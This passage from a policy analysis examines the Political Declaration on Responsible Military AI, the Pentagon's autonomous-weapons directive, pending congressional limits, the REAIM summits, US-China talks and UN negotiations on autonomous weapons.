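The entries on manipulation, area and termination follow Senator Ruben Gallego's summary of the directive, quoted in DefenseScoop (2026). The declaration's oversight provision has no exception for urgent need, whereas the directive lets the deputy secretary of defense grant waivers. This probably makes no difference, since a waiver from the department's second-ranking official is a form of senior oversight.

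Deactivation is the hard case, because an operator cannot send a stop order through a jammed link. The February 2023 text, which Duke University reprinted, would have had states build in the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", but it did not specify whether a person had to do this. On a strict reading, a person must always be able to call off the drone, which would rule out attacks without a link. The Army could comply by making the drone shut down whenever it lost contact, but then any enemy with a jammer could defeat it, which would be the kind of military disadvantage Dunlap feared.

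On a looser reading, the Army could install a timer and a geographic boundary that disarm the warhead automatically. These would also make the drone less effective, since the timer may run out before the drone finds a tank. They limit the harm a faulty drone can do, but less than an off-switch would. If the drone mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle in its first minute, inside the boundary, neither device will stop it.

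The November 2023 text makes deactivation only one example of a safeguard, so the Army could instead cite the timer, the boundary or a narrow list of permitted targets. As long as the directive stays in force, the declaration adds almost nothing to what the Pentagon already requires for this drone. It could matter more if the pending rewrite weakened the directive. The United States would still have publicly promised testing and safeguards, and allies could press it to keep that promise, although the wording is loose enough that officials could easily dispute what it requires.

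### The fight over a binding limit

The debate over whether limits on military AI reduce US advantage has since moved to Congress, which is considering writing such limits into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defence bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Arms Control Association reports that the section on autonomous weapons largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The section also borrows from the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Kelly introduced. The Republican majority accepted the text, and the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its members evidently thought limits were compatible with rapid adoption.

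The committee's text would write the directive's review process into law and go well beyond the declaration in detail. As the Arms Control Association describes it, weapons would have to:

- allow supervision by human operators and include a method of intervention or termination
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

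The drone in the example would have difficulty meeting several of these requirements, because supervision, monitoring data and manual control all seem to depend on a working link. Compliance would depend largely on whether lawyers accepted supervision before the jamming starts, or a built-in cut-off, as sufficient. A strict interpretation could rule out the weapon altogether, which the declaration does not do. Dunlap's objection is therefore stronger against this bill than against the declaration, at least for weapons that forces need to use under heavy jamming.

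Delay is a more immediate concern. The bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress approved both, programmes could have to wait for testers.

A waiver would reduce the loss of military advantage, but the proposals treat waivers differently. Basumallik and colleagues found that the Senate committee's text does not directly address the directive's waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether that waiver would survive. Senator Elissa Slotkin's separate bill would let the defence secretary waive its limits in "extraordinary circumstances". Another bill, from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would require a joint resolution of Congress before the secretary could use fully autonomous weapons.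 The House's looser defence bill would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify which humans are responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force.

Critics of the Slotkin and Gillibrand bills mostly think they are too weak. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told Responsible Statecraft that Slotkin's undefined standard of "appropriate" human judgment could make the law meaningless. John Ramming Chappell, of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, preferred a congressional vote to waivers that leave the decision to the executive branch. Michael Klare considered the exceptions in both bills very strict, but conceded that a determined Pentagon would find a way around Congress. Requiring a vote for each weapon would be the strongest check on misuse but also the slowest option in a crisis, so Dunlap's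 concern about a fast-moving enemy deserves some weight.

Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could write all or part of the directive into law while keeping some power to waive it, and let any detailed rules expire after a year or two unless Congress renews them. This seems a sensible answer to the worry about rigidity, because lawmakers would have to revisit the rules as they learned of their drawbacks. Lawmakers would also have some evidence to use, because Congress already requires annual reports on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Since the 2026 defence act, it has also required notice of any waiver within 30 days, including the reason and expected duration.

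The Senate bill then stalled on the floor when a motion to end debate on whether to take it up failed on 14 July, by 50 votes to 46 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared a bill that the full House had passed with one that had cleared only the Senate committee. *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reported on 26 October that Hegseth had announced initiatives to speed up the adoption of drones and AI while Congress considered safeguards.

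## Can the declaration shape behaviour without China, Russia or active American backing?

In the January 2024 CSIS interview, Gregory Allen asked Michael Horowitz what it meant that neither Russia nor China had endorsed the declaration. Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, replied that its measures are good governance, that every country benefits when military AI behaves predictably, and that the United States hoped all countries would join. He did not say why the two governments had stayed out, or how Washington might bring them in.

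His answer suggests that their absence matters little. If well-tested drones are in China's interest, China will test its drones whether or not it endorses the declaration. By the same reasoning, the existing endorsers would test theirs anyway, so the declaration would add very little. The declaration matters most when a government is tempted to cut corners, for example by fielding a system early in case a rival does so first, and in such cases it matters a lot if the rival hasn't endorsed it.

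According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in February 2026 that governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma", in which everyone would gain from restraint but each fears being the only one to show it. His view fits anything that causes months of delay, but Horowitz's fits basic testing and training, since an army that neglects them endangers its own troops.

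Making weapons predictable also doesn't stop a government from using them to do deliberate harm. When Allen raised the possibility of Russian autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Horowitz said that American concern would probably be about how Russia was using its technology rather than about autonomy itself. Allen added that a military that deliberately bombs hospitals with remotely piloted weapons would presumably do the same with autonomous ones. Even if Russia had endorsed the declaration, its endorsement would therefore have done little about the conduct that worried both men most.

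### Why the two rivals stayed out

China joined the "Call to Action" at the first REAIM summit in 2023, the Lincoln Daily News reported, so it evidently had no objection in principle to voluntary statements on military AI. It did not endorse the declaration, which the United States launched at the same summit, plausibly because Washington had written it. The declaration also asks for more than the Call to Action did, so its content may have mattered too.

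Russia has complained openly about being presented with texts that other countries wrote. In Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), an account of UN talks in Geneva that June, Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury report that Russian delegates called REAIM "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions on everyone else. REAIM's organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. Russia could also call the declaration a ready-made solution, since the United States drafted it and then revised it with its partners.

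### What happened to American backing

Under President Joe Biden, the State Department recruited endorsers and helped run their meetings. That changed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, released that July, focused on the private sector and largely avoided the question of military norms, according to Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* (2025).

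In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN General Assembly resolution that set up informal talks on military AI, and it did not attend them in June 2026. Earlier in 2026 it also opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission, so the commission could meet only informally. Vestner and Cleobury report that the administration regards a UN role in deciding the future of AI as a violation of national sovereignty.

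That objection does not obviously apply to the declaration, which is voluntary, American in origin and outside the UN. Even so, Vestner and Cleobury write that the United States "has suspended its efforts" on it, despite considerable support among like-minded states. They give no date and describe no announcement. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, which cites research from February 2026, gives a slightly different account, in which nobody has rescinded the declaration but it seems to get little attention.

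Both accounts can be true, since a government can stop organising meetings without withdrawing its endorsement. Neither account quotes an official American statement that withdraws, suspends or reaffirms the declaration, so they are better evidence of inactivity than of a formal decision. The plenary that officials had planned for 2025 apparently did not take place, which also suggests inactivity.

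Inactivity would still be hard to reconcile with the American promise to keep talking to the other endorsers and to promote the measures elsewhere. But American practice has not necessarily changed, because the Pentagon could keep applying its rules on testing and senior review even if the State Department did not promote the declaration abroad. The pending rewrite of Directive 3000.09 threatens those rules more directly.

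### The summit in A Coruña

The third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, gives some idea of how military AI diplomacy fares without American support. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, compared with about 60 for each of the two earlier documents. The United States and China declined, and Horowitz and Kahn noted that both had sent much smaller delegations than they had to the Seoul summit in 2024.

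The United States did not leave the Political Declaration when it declined to endorse the Spanish document. The two texts come from separate processes, and a government can endorse either one without the other. They are easy to confuse because several headlines called the Spanish document a "declaration", including one in Dawn and Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

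The 20 principles in the A Coruña document largely overlap with those in the declaration. They include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, thorough testing, and training for operators. They also encourage governments to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". Washington is therefore unlikely to have refused because the principles were new to it, though it may have disliked particular wording or the forum.

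The fall from about 60 endorsers to 35 is a bad sign for the declaration, because governments that adopt a norm to follow important states may abandon it if those states do. Delegates told reporters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn likewise thought it was hard for governments to commit to principles that the great powers might oppose.

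Besides American reluctance, the text itself may have deterred some governments. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies than before. The declaration's wording is looser, so it might have kept more of its supporters in the same circumstances. Still, 35 governments accepted the more concrete text even though neither power did.

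Li Chijiang, a senior arms control official at China's foreign ministry, led the country's delegation to the meeting and presented a Chinese concept of "human-centered" military AI, according to Geopolitechs. Beijing seems willing to discuss the subject and promote its own vocabulary for it, but this does not mean it is close to accepting anyone else's.

### Should Washington return, or should others take over?

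Jacob Stokes, Paul Scharre and Josh Wallin of CNAS want the United States to lead again. In their November 2025 article for Breaking Defense, they called the Biden-era policies "largely nonpartisan" and told the Trump administration that it could use them to compete with China. They had three recommendations:

- Work with allies so that their military AI is compatible with America's, by sharing models, technical standards and testing methods.
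- Build on the declaration, with the State Department organising exchanges on how to make sure AI-enabled weapons perform as designed.
- Talk to China about shared dangers, above all AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The article appeals to the Trump administration's priorities. It argues that allied forces can contribute more to defence, as Trump wants, only if their systems work with American ones. It also argues that accidents could turn the public against military AI and slow its adoption, a shrewd point to make to an administration that wants to move faster.

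Compatibility is a weak argument for the declaration, though, because close allies can work on it elsewhere. Horowitz told CSIS that Australia, Britain and the United States were developing an algorithm through AUKUS, their defence partnership, to let their patrol aircraft use data from one another's sonobuoys, which are floating sensors for finding submarines. That work needs shared data and export licences, which the declaration's 58 endorsements do not provide. The declaration is more useful with countries outside such partnerships, which have no other regular way to learn how the Pentagon tests its AI.

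Horowitz and Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations a week after the A Coruña summit, started from the premise that the United States was stepping back. They wanted middle powers to press on with REAIM however much the United States and China took part. If these governments waited for American policy to settle, they argued, armed forces would keep adopting AI under patchy rules or none, with little chance to learn from one another, and diplomats might write policies that no longer fitted the technology.

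The suggestion that REAIM absorb some of the declaration's capacity-building work is partly practical. REAIM's founders and the governments that led the declaration's working groups alongside the United States could run workshops on legal reviews or training without American help. They would find it harder to replace the Pentagon's experience, because few other armed forces have tested so many autonomous systems.

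REAIM also meets too rarely to do this work alone. Kenya will host the next summit in Nairobi in April 2027, 14 months after the last one. Vestner and Cleobury suggest that the summits could give countries of the global south better access to the companies and researchers developing the technology. The centre on AI, peace and security that UNIDIR opened in Geneva in June 2026 might be better suited to regular training, since it is permanent and its work includes capacity building.

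The CNAS plan would do more if Washington adopted it, because it would bring back the country with the most expertise to share and the most military capability to restrain. But it depends on an administration that declined to endorse even the A Coruña principles three months after the article appeared. Horowitz and Kahn's plan needs only governments that are already willing. Its drawback is that the world's most capable armed forces might have no part in it, and nobody would press the United States to keep its own promises.

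### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The administration has been more willing to talk to China directly. In November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from a research centre at Tsinghua University. By November the arrangements included a formal dialogue and an emergency channel for AI incidents, which were the subject of an event called Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*

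On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

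Taken literally, Bessent's version is stricter than the declaration or the Pentagon's own policy, since neither requires a person to approve each strike. Either the two leaders agreed to something that American forces do not now do, or "involved" has a loose meaning. An officer choosing where to switch the system on might be enough, for example.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai had warned about this kind of ambiguity two months earlier. He and Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, set out a Chinese and an American view in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Jiang wanted China and the United States to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

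Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one side could tell the other that a strange operation was an accident before anyone retaliated. Neither government had publicly endorsed these ideas by mid-September.

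These proposals address the same danger as Kahn's confidence-building argument, and they include the rival whose reaction matters, which the declaration has never done. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers. AsiaOne cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who recalled that Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. She thinks Chinese officers will not talk until their leaders have decided how to respond, which may take days.

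So far the bilateral talks have bypassed the declaration. They concentrate on nuclear weapons and emergencies, and do nothing for an endorser such as Malawi that wants help with testing standards. The two governments could still use its content. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Stokes and his colleague Daniel Remler suggested that the two leaders "refresh" the American principles in "an international framework launched in 2023" and have their military officials work out the details.

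Stokes and Remler's article describes a framework that is clearly the declaration, although it does not name it. They say it has 54 other supporters, fewer than the State Department listed in late 2024, so they may have used an older count. In response to the worry that a deal would constrain the United States more than China, they argue that an established policy lets American diplomats speak clearly and with authority. That is a modest but realistic use for the declaration. Beijing would probably insist on changing the text, and a jointly revised version might be worth more than a Chinese endorsement of the current one.

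### The United Nations route

The UN now has two relevant strands of work. One concerns autonomous weapons and takes place in the long-running CCW talks. The other began with the informal talks of June 2026 and concerns military AI as a whole. The three powers have taken different positions in each forum:

| Forum | Subject | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | All military AI | Endorsed it; has reportedly suspended its efforts | Has not endorsed | Has not endorsed |
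| REAIM 2026 | All military AI | Attended, did not endorse | Attended, did not endorse | Received no invitation |
| General Assembly talks | All military AI | Voted against, stayed away | Voted in favour, attended | Voted against, attended |
| CCW talks | Autonomous weapons | Proposed a non-binding outcome | Publicly favours a binding one | Has resisted binding rules |

On 21 November 2026 the CCW's members agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stressed that the agreement lacked a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban.

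Even a successful CCW text on autonomous weapons would not replace the declaration, which covers much more than weapons. It could go further than the declaration on autonomous weapons by setting actual limits, and China, Russia and the United States would all have helped write it. Their involvement also makes strong limits unlikely, because the CCW works by consensus and any one of them can block the result.

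The General Assembly strand is the more likely successor. Vestner and Cleobury report that most states at the June talks wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured a working group open to every country. Some suggested it focus on confidence-building measures or how to design responsible systems, which is close to the declaration's subject matter. China supported the idea. Russia did not object to a dialogue, provided it worked by consensus and included all the big powers.

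Such a group would bring in China, and perhaps Russia, but probably lose the United States. Vestner and Cleobury think the current administration would almost certainly not take part, although a later one could. They suggest that a consensus rule might make Washington and Moscow more open to joining, since each could block anything it disliked. But either could also block any standard stricter than those already in the declaration.
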